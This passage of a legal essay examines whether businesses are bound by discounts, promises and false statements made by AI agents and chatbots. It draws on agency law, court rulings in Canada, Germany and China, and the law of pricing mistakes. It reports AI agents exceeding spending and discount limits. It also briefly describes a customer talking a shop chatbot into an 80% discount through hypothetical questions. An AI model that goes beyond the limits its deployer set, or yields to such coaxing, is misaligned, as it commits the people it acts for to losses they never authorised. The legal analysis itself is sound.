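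A principal ratifies an unauthorised deal by adopting it afterwards, and the deal then binds the principal as if the agent had had authority from the start. A principal can ratify in words or by conduct, such as knowingly keeping the customer's payment, but must know the important facts and accept the deal as a whole. If a sales manager in Case A sees that the AI agent gave 15% off but still charges the customer $8,500 and books the delivery, the retailer cannot later ask for another $500. Some businesses choose to stand by such mistakes. Desai and Riedl's *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* mentions a company founder who honoured prices the company's software had wrongly quoted to customers.

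Automation makes ratification harder to prove. If the retailer's systems take the payment and dispatch the furniture without anyone looking at the order, no person has learned of the excessive discount or decided to accept it. Ratification must also come from someone with the power to approve the deal. In *East Asia*, Joenoes and the second director approved the sale at a board meeting, but the Privy Council held that their approval had no effect because their undisclosed personal interest disqualified both of them from voting. An automatic email confirming the AI agent's discount probably would not count as ratification either, since nobody with authority has considered the discount.

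### Can software be an agent at all?

The Restatement's drafters did not think apparent authority applies to computer programs. In an official comment to section 1.04, they wrote that programs "are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The textbook author Kleinberger (2011) agrees that a program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The definition of agency also supports this view, because it requires the agent to be a person who consents to act for the principal.

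Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* points out two weaknesses in the comment. The drafters qualified it with "at present", which suggests that advances in technology could change the rule. They also cited only one article in support and did not mention earlier opposing scholarship.

Section 2.03 may also allow an AI agent to have apparent authority, because it refers to the apparent authority of "an agent or other actor". The counterparty can therefore succeed without an agency relationship, for example after dealing with an employee whom the company had secretly dismissed. So software's inability to consent to act for anyone does not by itself rule out apparent authority. But the section does not specify whether an "actor" must be a person, and section 3.05, on who can be an agent, mentions only persons.

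Another approach is to treat the person or business using the software as the agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* (2026), an anonymous position paper, describes a hypothetical literary agency called LitAI that uses AI agents to pitch manuscripts to publishers. A writer's legal agent would be LitAI, which would be fully responsible for what the software did. The software could not even be a subagent, someone an agent appoints to help, because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and put the principal's interests ahead of the appointing agent's. Software has no assets to cover that liability, and developers' instructions override those of users.

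This works well for a business that has undertaken to represent someone. It is less useful in Case A, where the AI agent deals with customers for the retailer that deployed it. Customers may not always realise whom such an agent represents. *Agents Aren't Agents* describes a traveller who asks Alaska Airlines' AI agent to book a flight for under $300. The AI agent is serving the traveller's interests, but the traveller is still legally the counterparty.

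In Case C, a consumer's shopping agent spends $5,000 despite a $500 limit. The company that provides the shopping agent could be the consumer's legal agent if it had agreed to act for the consumer. But providers often use their terms of service to narrow what they owe users, and a seller would rarely know those terms.

### The competing answers

The simplest answer is to treat everything an AI agent does as the act of the person who uses it. This fits the Restatement's description of programs as instruments. On this view, the retailer in Case A has offered 15% off, and its private limit is irrelevant. The consumer in Case C has ordered $5,000 of goods. The counterparty has little to prove, and courts don't have to decide what authority a program can hold.

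Pure attribution becomes awkward when the counterparty knows about the limit. Suppose the shopping agent in Case C sends the seller its user's full instructions along with the order, including the $500 limit. Under pure attribution, the order is still the consumer's act. To release the consumer, a court would need another reason, such as the principle in *Lucy v. Zehmer* that people cannot enforce words they know the speaker did not mean.

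Pure attribution also weakens the rule that agents cannot establish their own authority just by claiming it. If everything an AI agent writes counts as the retailer's own statement, the agent's claim that it can authorize an 80% discount is an assurance from the retailer. The customer in Case B could improve their legal position by prompting the system for more assurances.

A second group of scholars would apply agency law by analogy. As *Governing AI Agents* reports, Chopra and White suggested in 2011 that AI agents could be "constructive agents", which courts would treat as agents for some purposes although they are not legally agents. Scholz made the same suggestion in 2017. Scherer argues that agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to act against their instructions. Chopra and White's work also suggests that the case for using agency law grows stronger as systems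 become more autonomous.

The analogy between AI agents and human agents suits apparent authority better than other parts of agency law. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and it is hard to say what a program reasonably believes. The analogy is also weak for the rules that discipline agents. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law*, a principal allows an agent to spend up to $100 on overnight delivery, and the agent spends $150. A human agent would owe the extra $50, but a program has no money to pay it.

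In Case A, apparent authority leads to the same result as pure attribution, because the customer could reasonably believe that the AI agent had authority to give 15%. In Case C, the result depends on what the consumer did. If the consumer linked the shopping agent to their own account with the seller, the seller's belief is traceable to the consumer, and a private $500 limit is no defence. But if the shopping agent stated that it was buying for a named person and the consumer did nothing to confirm this, the seller had only the agent's word. And if the seller had read the $500 instruction, it could not reasonably believe that the agent had authority to spend $5,000. Pure attribution binds the consumer in all three situations.

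Often the seller will not know that software placed the order, because it came from the consumer's account. A seller who thinks the consumer placed the order personally has no belief about an agent's authority, so attribution fits these facts better than apparent authority. Section 2.06 of the Restatement covers the reverse situation, in which the counterparty knows about the agent but not the principal. An undisclosed principal cannot rely on private instructions that reduce the agent's authority below what the counterparty would reasonably have expected if it had known about the principal. The reason for disregarding private limits seems just as good when the hidden party is the agent.

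Other scholars doubt that agency law helps. Bellia argued in 2001 that treating bots as agents with actual authority would create a relationship "unrecognizable as one of principal-agent". Bayern (2021) objects that agency law needlessly complicates the response to unexpected actions by algorithms and introduces new ambiguities. Chesterman (2021) points out that principals are not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. Agency law might therefore release users from liability when their AI agents have gone furthest beyond their authority.

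Bellia's objection mostly concerns actual authority. Chesterman's is a real worry, but a user avoids being bound on this ground only if the counterparty had no reasonable belief, traceable to the user, that the agent had authority. Bayern's is the hardest to answer because, in Cases A and B, a court could ask whether a reasonable customer would have taken the AI agent's words as the retailer's serious offer, and probably reach the same results without mentioning authority.

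Some offers are plainly serious but still doubtful. Suppose a retailer's AI agent offers a customer 40% off and explains that the retailer is clearing old stock. The customer has no reason to think this is a joke, but may doubt that the retailer lets its AI agent give such a large discount. That is a doubt about the agent's authority, whatever a court calls it.

A fourth group uses agency law as a guide to design and policy. *Governing AI Agents* expressly leaves aside whether agency law applies to AI agents. Kolt uses it to identify problems, such as how an AI agent should interpret incomplete instructions and when it should ask the user to clarify them. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* also draws on agency law only by analogy, but criticises Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals when agency law also protects counterparties.

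Desai and Riedl also think software can ensure that counterparties know the limits of an agent's authority, which the law of human agency cannot do. In Case C, the seller's system might check the shopping agent's limit and reject the $5,000 order. This would prevent the dispute, but a court would still need a rule for an order that went through unchecked.

A court could combine attribution with the central idea of apparent authority by treating the offer as the deployer's act and then asking whether the counterparty could reasonably have trusted it. The choice between the two approaches would still affect who has to prove what. A person who relies on apparent authority generally has to prove it, so the customer in Case A would need evidence of how the retailer presented its AI agent. If the offer counts as the retailer's own, the customer may need little more than the chat transcript, and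 the retailer would have to prove a defence such as mistake.

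## What have courts decided about promises made by chatbots?

Tribunals in Canada and Germany have held businesses responsible for false statements by chatbots on the businesses' websites. A Chinese court refused to enforce a general-purpose chatbot's promise to pay its user. None of the three enforced a chatbot's promise as a contract. The Canadian claimant won on negligent misrepresentation and the German claimant under unfair competition law, so neither ruling settles whether a retailer must honour a discount that its AI agent offered.

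### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page stating that the airline gave no reduction after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction six days after buying the first. Air Canada refused, although one of its employees later admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

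*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, is probably the best-known ruling on a business's liability for its chatbot. Moffatt had no lawyer and never mentioned negligent misrepresentation, but the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, read the complaint as a claim for that tort. In Canada, it requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss.

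Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers answered that the chatbot was just a part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. This was enough to attribute the chatbot's statements to the airline, and Rivers did not ask what authority the chatbot had. Later accounts, including Hinojosa's, present the separate-entity theory as Air Canada's own argument, but it was the tribunal's interpretation of that argument.

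On reliance, Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on another page of the same site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which part was accurate, so trusting the chatbot was reasonable. Moffatt had also looked into bereavement fares before booking and persistently pursued the refund afterwards, which helped to show that they had really relied on the chatbot's answer. The decision does not record whether Moffatt opened the link. The tribunal's reasoning would protect a customer who had read both versions much less well, because that customer would have known that they conflicted.

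Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The tribunal's line items add up to C$670.88, but two arithmetic errors reduced the award by C$20.) Damages for this tort should put the claimant where they would have been without the false statement, and Moffatt said they would not have flown at such short notice at full fare. But Rivers treated the bereavement fare as the market value of the flights and awarded the difference between that and the price paid. Moffatt therefore received roughly what the chatbot had promised, as if the promise had been binding. In Case A, a furniture retailer's AI agent offered a customer an unauthorised 15% discount. That customer could not count on the same treatment and might recover nothing under the usual measure.

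The tribunal had little evidence about the chatbot. Air Canada did not say what kind of system it was, so Rivers used a general description of chatbots. The decision does not describe any testing or monitoring by the airline, so the finding of carelessness is based on the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, but Rivers rejected that defence because the airline did not produce the relevant text. The figure for the bereavement fare came from Moffatt's account of a phone call, which the airline did not contradict.

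Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental development from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. It may not have gone even that far, since nobody told the tribunal whether this chatbot was pre-programmed. Law academics criticized the decision at once in an email exchange reproduced in Daly's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024). Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, and another contributor wondered what the missing terms were and whether they would have held up against a consumer. The tribunal might have had to answer that question if Air Canada had been better prepared.

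### Two doctors without a specialism

The German case also concerned a false statement, but a consumer association brought it and nobody had to prove a loss. Aesthetify, a company based in Recklinghausen, sells minimally invasive beauty treatments. Its two directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on Aesthetify's website whether the two doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot replied that they were, and offered to book an appointment. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training. In reply to two more questions, the chatbot gave them specialist titles that do not exist.

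The association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sent the company a warning letter. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off immediately. It then added an instruction to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". But the company would not sign a binding undertaking or pay €260 towards the cost of the letter. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered it to pay the €260 and stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The association has published the judgment.

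German unfair competition law prohibits misleading commercial acts likely to lead consumers into decisions they would not otherwise make. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot's answers were not its acts, because the system produced them autonomously, without a human deciding what to say. It added that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's website text and FAQs, which contained nothing false about the directors' qualifications.

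The court held Aesthetify responsible even assuming that the chatbot was as autonomous as the company claimed. It relied on a 2021 decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated the output of a contract-writing program as the act of the company behind it, even though the program produced each document without human involvement. Aesthetify had likewise chosen to put the chatbot on its website and could influence what it said. California's AB 316 bars defendants from making a similar argument about autonomy.

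The court cited how easily the company had fixed the problem as proof of that influence. This is the weaker part of its reasoning, since a filter for one word does not show control over everything else the chatbot might say. This test would also seem to make a company less responsible for a chatbot that was harder to correct. The company's decision to deploy the chatbot is a firmer basis for responsibility, because it does not depend on how well anyone can control the system.

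The judges also concluded that Aesthetify would lose even if liability depended on the company's care. People considering cosmetic procedures obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and the company advertised the specialist titles of other doctors it employed. A careful business would have expected the question and the risk of an invented answer, and dealt with both before launch.

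Finally, Aesthetify argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and check what they are told. The court found no general experience to support this. In its view, many consumers place especially strong trust in computer-generated answers because they think machines make fewer errors than people. It added that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot that its customers distrusted. The judges cited no survey to support their claim about consumers, and the company's decision is weak evidence of trust, since a business might install a chatbot because it is cheaper than staff. Still, a company that invites customers to ask its chatbot questions will struggle to argue that they should not have believed the answers.

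The court did not have to decide whether a business is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with leading questions, because the questions here were neutral. It also did not consider whether any patient had a contract or a claim for damages. It gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a case note by the law firm CMS, listed the judgment as not yet final in June 2026.

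### A promise of 100,000 yuan

Unlike the other two tribunals, the Hangzhou Internet Court had to decide whether a promise was binding. According to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in the Chinese legal newspaper 浙江法治报, a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot app in June 2025 about applying to a university. The app gave wrong information about one of the university's campuses and kept repeating that the campus existed after Liang corrected it. It then wrote, in City News Service's translation (*AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay*), "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan". When Liang showed it the university's official admissions information, the app admitted the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

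Many reports of the case give one reason for the result, that an AI cannot express legal intent. The court actually gave four reasons why the promise did not bind the developer, as 浙江法治报 reports:

- An AI is not a person in law, so it cannot act as anyone's messenger, agent or representative.
- The developer had not used the model as a tool to set or communicate an intention of its own.
- Social attitudes and trading customs did not yet give a user grounds for reasonable reliance on a randomly generated promise.
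- Nothing showed that the developer had outwardly indicated that it was willing to be bound by what the model generated.

The court would not have needed its other reasons if an AI's lack of legal status were enough on its own. American law also denies legal status to software, yet UETA lets software form contracts for the people who use it. The court's other reasons depend on this developer, this app and current habits, so any of them could fail to protect a different business. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the case for the newspaper, says the court also considered clear wording in the user agreement.

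Liang's claim over the wrong information failed too. The court classed the app as a service, not a product, so the developer was liable only if it was at fault. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, explains that Chinese rules require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, but not to guarantee it. The developer had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It had also used standard techniques to reduce errors, such as retrieving relevant documents before answering. Liang said the misinformation had made them miss a chance to apply, but offered no evidence, and the court found that the misinformation had not materially affected their decision about where to apply.

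Neither side appealed, so the judgment is in effect. The court announced it on 29 December 2025 but, according to CTILS, had not published the full text by February 2026. Its exact reasoning is therefore known mainly from summaries. This matters because the ruling depends on how four reasons fit together.

### Can all three rulings be right?

The outcomes can be reconciled because the chatbots had different roles. Air Canada's chatbot was describing Air Canada's refund policy, and Aesthetify's was describing Aesthetify's doctors. Each company knew the correct information, had set up the chatbot to answer its own customers, and stood to gain if they booked. The Hangzhou app was answering a question about a university unconnected to its developer when it promised that the developer would pay if the answer was wrong. Users of a general chatbot have little reason to think that its developer has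 authorized it to promise compensation.

This difference also affects what care a court can expect. An airline can check its chatbot's answers about refunds against a short written policy. The Hangzhou court thought it unrealistic to expect the developer of a general-purpose app to verify every answer, because users can ask about anything. The Hamm court was much harder on the company before it, but its reasoning about care is consistent with that view, because it stressed how predictable the question about specialist titles was.

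The claimants had also behaved differently. Moffatt bought two tickets because of what the chatbot had written. Liang was already arguing with the app when the promise appeared, and had told it that its information was wrong. Liang seems to have acted on the promise mainly by suing.

Swapping the facts of the two cases gives a rough test of this explanation. Suppose Air Canada's chatbot had told Moffatt, "If I'm wrong about the 90 days, we'll pay you C$20,000." Moffatt would still have had a good claim for the fare difference, but a poor one for the C$20,000, because airlines do not bet with passengers on whether their information is correct. Suppose instead that the Hangzhou app had told a paying subscriber that the developer refunded unused months, and the subscriber had renewed for a year because of it. The app would have been stating the developer's own terms on the developer's behalf,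 and the subscriber would have a much better argument than Liang had. So the subject of the promise seems to matter at least as much as the type of chatbot.

### Where the rulings conflict

The courts disagree about how much an ordinary person trusts an AI system. In Hamm, the judges thought that many consumers trust machines more than people. The Hangzhou court thought that society did not yet treat a chatbot's promises as reliable, and Xiao Wan, who heads the court's cross-border trade division, wrote in 浙江法治报 that the public should check what chatbots tell them against other sources. Part of the difference is that the Hamm court was describing what consumers do, while the Hangzhou court was describing what they are entitled to do. But a rule on reasonable reliance has to start from some view of the ordinary user, and the two courts' views are nearly opposite.

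A second German ruling sharpens the conflict because it did not involve a customer-service chatbot. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for the AI summaries in its search results. Google had argued that users can check the information and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Like the Hangzhou app's answers, these summaries can cover almost any subject, yet the German court attributed them to the company, while the Chinese court accepted warnings and standard precautions as a defence. Google's case concerned information and not a promise to pay, so a German court might still have refused to enforce the promise of 100,000 yuan to Liang. But the two approaches would probably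 lead to different results on the wrong information about the campus.

In the United States, a Georgia judge reached a result closer to the Hangzhou decision in May 2025, dismissing radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI over a false statement ChatGPT generated (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*). The judge found neither negligence nor actual malice by the company. Defamation has its own rules on fault, so the decision is only indirect evidence of how an American court would treat a chatbot's promise.

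The Hangzhou ruling is hardest to apply to a business that uses an AI agent to make deals. In Case A, the retailer had its AI agent quote prices, and so used it to communicate an intention to sell. A customer could argue that the court's objection, that the developer had not used its model as a tool, therefore does not apply. The retailer would answer that it intended discounts of no more than 10%, and so never used the agent to communicate an intention to give 15%. CTILS describes the court as looking for evidence of a specific intention to pay compensation, which helps the retailer. If Chinese courts require a specific intention behind each offer, businesses there could disown any figure outside the limits they had privately set. That would depart from UETA and from the rules on apparent authority, under which a private limit does not bind a customer who has no reason to suspect it.

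Trading customs are also changing. Internet Info Agency's *China's First National Standard for Human-AI Customer Service Collaboration Takes Effect* (2026) reports that a Chinese national standard in force since September 2026 assigns simple enquiries to AI and requires businesses to provide clearly visible access to human staff. Assigning these enquiries to AI makes it harder to argue that relying on a service chatbot is never reasonable. But the standard might also weaken the case of a customer who accepts an extraordinary promise, because the customer should easily be able to ask a person to confirm it.

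### Disputes that ended without a judgment

Some of the clearest examples of chatbots making actual offers never reached a judge. *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026) recounts a CBC News report about Zach Giacomelli, who faced a large repair bill and wanted to sell a 2021 BMW X3 back to BMW Toronto. The dealership's chatbot, "Quinn", texted him an offer of C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on the car. Giacomelli did not know Quinn was software until a salesperson phoned to withdraw the offer and said the dealership would pay C$20,000 at most. Carscoops reports that the dealership reinstated the original offer after CBC contacted it, and Giacomelli accepted. The sales manager said that a human employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the loan balance as the price the dealership would pay.

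Giacomelli might not have won in court, having replied to the offer by asking for more. According to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*, the counteroffer was C$28,000, and Quinn answered that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested a visit to "lock in today at 3:30". A counteroffer normally ends the offer it responds to, so Giacomelli could no longer simply accept C$27,162.79. The dealership owed C$28,000 if "sounds reasonable" was an acceptance, but there was no contract if it was only an encouraging remark before a meeting to settle the deal. A lawyer whom CBC consulted thought it reasonable for Giacomelli to believe there was an agreement, because the chatbot had arranged the meeting. But an appointment to "lock in" a deal also suggests that something remained to be done. On either reading, a court applying contract law would have been unlikely to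 choose the reinstated figure, which was a compromise.

The authority question looks easier, because Giacomelli was dealing with someone the dealership had put in charge of its messages about buying cars, and people in that job usually quote prices. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026) argues that an AI system should not make binding purchase offers without defined controls and human approval. That is sensible advice for dealers, but a customer cannot tell whether a dealer has followed it.

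A home-warranty dispute in Utah would have made a stronger test case. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* reports that Robert Brown, whose air conditioner was failing, turned down an arrangement from Choice Home Warranty that would have cost $1,800. He had read in the contract that the company could pay cash instead of replacing the unit, so he asked for "the maximum payout of $3,000.00". He was told in the chat window that he would get the $3,000, and later messages confirmed that the payment was on its way. When no money came, an employee told Brown by phone that the company had been using an AI system for about a week and that it was miscommunicating with customers.

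Here the chatbot accepted a definite proposal about the company's own contract, for a sum Brown understood the contract to allow. Brown was giving up a replacement unit in return, so the exchange had the main elements of a bargain. The company at first refused to pay, but did so after KSL contacted it. Katie Hass, the director of Utah's Division of Consumer Protection, told the broadcaster that "The chatbot did it" would be no excuse for deceptive practices. Utah has since adopted new rules on what chatbots can do in consumer transactions, according to KSL's *Utah lawmakers bolster AI consumer protection laws*.

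BMW Toronto and Choice Home Warranty changed their minds and paid after a journalist called. Their payments are poor evidence of what the law requires, because a company may prefer losing a few thousand dollars to defending a broken promise on the news. Customers whose stories don't interest a reporter may not be paid.

The small British shop whose chatbot generated a code for 80% off refused to honour it. According to dev.ua, the owner had set up the chatbot to help visitors find their way around the site and to take orders or contact details. The customer talked it into a 25% discount, raised that to 80%, and threatened to sue when the owner cancelled an order worth about £8,000. A less reliable account, King of Computer Media's *UK E-commerce Giant Faces Legal Battle* (2026), adds that the customer began by testing and praising the chatbot's arithmetic, then moved on to hypothetical discounts.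 If that is right, the customer's case is weak whether or not the chatbot had authority to offer discounts. Asking what an order would cost at 80% off is asking for a calculation, and a correct answer is not an offer to sell at that price. The customer would need a later message in which the chatbot actually offered the discount, and the generated code might count as one. Even then, a customer who had spent an hour producing the offer could hardly claim to have taken it at face value. The case would also raise, in an extreme form, the question about leading questions that the Hamm court left open.

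In 2023 a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1. HotHardware's *Airline Ordered To Pay Passenger Attending Funeral After Chatbot Lies About Fare* mentions this episode alongside the Air Canada case. Moffatt believed a plausible statement about a refund, whereas no sensible buyer would think a dealer meant to sell a new SUV for a dollar. Under the objective test in *Lucy v. Zehmer*, that would probably defeat a claim to the car, whatever authority the chatbot appeared to have.

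## When does a pricing error release the seller?

A seller who has made a binding contract can sometimes escape it by showing that the price was a mistake. This may be the best defence left for a business whose AI agent has offered too large a discount, because UETA makes it hard to deny that the offer was the business's own but still allows a defence of mistake. The existing cases concern misprints, mixed-up units and software faults. Courts have released a car dealer whose price was about a third too low, but have made a betting company pay a jackpot 54 times larger than the one it meant to award.

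Lawyers call an error by only one party a unilateral mistake. Under the objective test, the mistaken party is usually still bound by the contract, because people couldn't rely on contracts if one party's private error could undo them. American courts and courts that follow English law allow exceptions for different reasons, so a court in California could release a seller whom a court in London would hold to the contract.

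### The American rule

Under section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party can cancel a contract because of its own mistake if four conditions hold:

- when it made the contract, it was mistaken about a basic assumption behind the deal;
- the mistake has a material effect on the exchange, to that party's disadvantage;
- that party does not bear the risk of the mistake;
- either enforcement would be unconscionable, or the other party caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

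Under section 154, a party bears the risk of a mistake if the contract assigns it to that party, or if the party knew that its information was limited but treated it as good enough. A court can also assign the risk to a party because that is reasonable in the circumstances. Under section 157, carelessness does not rule out relief unless it amounts to a failure to act in good faith and meet reasonable standards of fair dealing. People can often avoid mistakes by taking care, so a stricter rule would leave few mistaken parties with a remedy.

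The Supreme Court of California applied these sections in *Donovan v. RRL Corp* (2001). A Lexus dealer had told a local newspaper to replace a 1995 Jaguar in its advertisement with a 1994 model priced at $25,995. The newspaper inserted the new price but left the 1995 car in place, which the dealer later advertised for $37,995. The day before he visited the dealer, Brian Donovan had seen similar Jaguars priced $8,000 to $10,000 higher. He test-drove the car, noticed its worn tyres and apparent rust, and offered $26,000. The salesperson looked at the advertisement and said it was a mistake.

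The court held that there was a contract. A California statute requires car dealers to sell at the advertised price, so a reader could reasonably treat the advertisement as an offer, and Donovan had accepted it. But the dealer could rescind, even though the trial judge had found that Donovan did not know about the mistake. The advertised price was $12,000, or 32%, below the intended price. The dealer had paid $35,000 for the car and would have lost more than $9,000 on the sale, while Donovan, who had only driven to the showroom, would have gained $12,000.

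Donovan's lack of reliance also counted against him. The dealer had offered to pay for his fuel, time and effort, and he had refused. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which a bidder could not rescind a mistaken bid because a contractor had reasonably relied on it and could not be restored to its earlier position. A customer who has spent money because of a wrong price is therefore in a better position than Donovan, unless the seller offers to cover the cost.

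Two of the six justices dissented, mainly because the dealer had never asked for rescission and neither side had presented evidence on whether enforcement would be unconscionable. Justice Werdegar thought the economic effect on the dealer was probably slight. Her remark points to a weakness in the majority's reasoning. The majority measured the unfairness against the price of one car rather than against the dealer's business, so a large retailer could obtain relief from a loss it would barely notice.

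### Snapping up an offer

In English law, whether a pricing error releases the seller depends first on what the buyer knew. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a judge said that a seller is not bound by a meaning of its promise that the buyer knew it did not intend. *Lucy v. Zehmer* allows for the same exception. Lawyers often describe the buyer in these cases as "snapping up" an offer.

The leading example is *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939). The sellers meant to offer Argentine hare skins at a price per piece but wrote a price per pound. There were about three skins to the pound, so the buyer would have paid roughly a third of the intended price. The court held that there was no contract, because the earlier negotiations had been about a price per piece, as was usual in the trade. A newcomer to the fur trade who received the same letter might have noticed nothing wrong.

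*Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), a Singapore Court of Appeal case, contains much more evidence about what buyers were thinking. In January 2003, an employee of a related company who was working on a training template accidentally changed the price of a laser printer on Digilandmall's websites from S$3,854 to S$66. Nobody at Digilandmall noticed for nearly five days. By then, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. The company refused to deliver, and six of the buyers sued. Those six had ordered 1,606 printers between them, according to *Unilateral Mistake at Common Law and in Equity*.

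The six buyers placed their orders in the middle of the night, after hearing about the price from one another. A friend told the first buyer that the price was probably wrong, and he replied, "damn don't tell me they realised their error already". He ordered 100 printers and emailed 54 friends and business associates, saying he did not know whether the price was an error. The third buyer looked up the normal price and ordered 760, hoping to make more than a million dollars. The fifth, a lawyer, said he had thought the model might be obsolete, but the trial judge wondered what he would have done with 100 obsolete commercial printers.

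All six buyers lost. The Singapore Court of Appeal held that a contract is void if the buyer actually knew of a fundamental mistake about its terms. A court can infer that knowledge from the circumstances, including what a reasonable person would have realised, and a buyer who deliberately ignores the obvious counts as knowing. If the buyer only ought to have known, the contract stands unless the buyer also behaved improperly, for example by suspecting a mistake and deliberately keeping quiet. A court may then set the contract aside on terms that protect innocent third parties, such as someone who has since bought one of the printers.

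This rule is narrower than the trial judge's, which required only that the buyers should have known of the error. It also seems narrower than section 153 of the Restatement, under which "reason to know" is enough if the other conditions hold. Yeo's *Unilateral Mistake in Contract* (2004) notes that the common-law test depends only on what the non-mistaken party perceived. Applying such a test means examining a state of mind, which was difficult in *Quoine v B2C2* because computer programs had traded with each other.

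The fourth buyer had the best case. He compared the price with the one on the company's other website, ordered 136 printers in five batches, and telephoned the company later that day to check. The appeal judges were slightly unsure whether he knew of the mistake, but they had no doubt that he suspected one. They said he should have waited until morning and asked the company before ordering. The company would have had a much harder time defeating someone who ordered a single printer for home use without looking up the normal price, but no such buyer was before the court.

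Donovan would probably have won under these rules. The Singapore judges discussed an English case, *Riverlate Properties v Paul* (1975), in which a landlord forgot to include a clause requiring the tenant to share the cost of repairs. The English Court of Appeal refused to undo the lease because the tenant had not known of the error and had done nothing underhand. Donovan, similarly, thought he was getting a very good price on a car with obvious faults. He lost in California because American law also protects a seller from a sufficiently harsh result, even if the buyer is innocent.

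### A price corrupted by software

German law can release a seller without proof that the buyer knew of the error or that the loss would be severe. Ackermann (2013) recounts a case that the Federal Court of Justice decided on 26 January 2005. An employee of an online seller set the price of a laptop at €2,650 and typed it into the company's stock system. Software copied the price to the website's database, but a transfer error changed it to €245. The court allowed the seller to rescind.

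The seller relied on section 119(1) of the German Civil Code, which lets people rescind a declaration if they were mistaken about its content or did not intend to make a declaration with that content, and would not have made it had they understood the situation. According to guidance from the German e-commerce association bevh, a seller who discovers the error must act without culpable delay and cannot rescind merely because it regrets a low price. Under section 122, a seller who rescinds must also compensate the buyer for losses from relying on the declaration, unless the buyer knew or should have known of the mistake. The buyer therefore loses the bargain but can usually recover reliance losses, which is close to what the dealer offered Donovan.

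Ackermann criticises the court in the laptop case for attributing an error to the seller without acknowledging that it was doing so. When a business divides up its work, a helper may make the mistake rather than the person who makes the declaration, and it is not obvious that the business should be able to plead the helper's mistake as its own. Other German judges have been less concerned about this. In a ruling on a later online sale, reproduced by TU Darmstadt, a court thought it made no difference whether someone had typed the wrong price or the system had corrupted it in transmission.

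### The wrong jackpot

England's High Court held a business to a software error of similar size in *Durber v PPB Entertainment Limited* (2025). In October 2020 Corrine Durber reached the jackpot round of an online game run by the bookmaker Paddy Power. She clicked to spin a wheel, which stopped at the "Monster Jackpot" of £1,097,132.71. The company paid her £20,265.14, the amount of the "Daily Jackpot". Its random number generator had selected the Daily Jackpot, but seven weeks earlier a supplier had mixed up the two prizes in the software that controlled the display.

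The screen showed Durber a prize 54 times the one the company meant to pay. In the Singapore case, the printer's intended price was 58 times the price on the website. The errors were similar in size, but Durber won without a trial and the printer buyers lost.

Paddy Power did not rely on the law of mistake, so the case is not authority that a mistake defence would have failed. The company relied instead on two of its standard terms, which made its server records override the screen and excluded liability for "systems or communications" errors. Mr Justice Ritchie held that the rules of the game took priority, and under those rules players spun the wheel "to determine which of the offered jackpot tiers will be won". He interpreted the exclusion as not covering a human programming error, because the equipment had done what it was programmed to do. He also held that the company had not drawn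 players' attention to either term and that both were unfair under consumer law.

Such a defence would have been difficult, however. A buyer can compare a printer's price with prices elsewhere, but a jackpot is supposed to be surprisingly large, and the wheel did have a segment for the Monster Jackpot. The High Court noted that the error would not have been obvious to Durber, and that the company had apparently not noticed it when it affected 13 other customers. The law of mistake is also mainly concerned with errors at the time of the contract, whereas the company had not misstated the terms on which Durber agreed to play and got the result wrong only afterwards.

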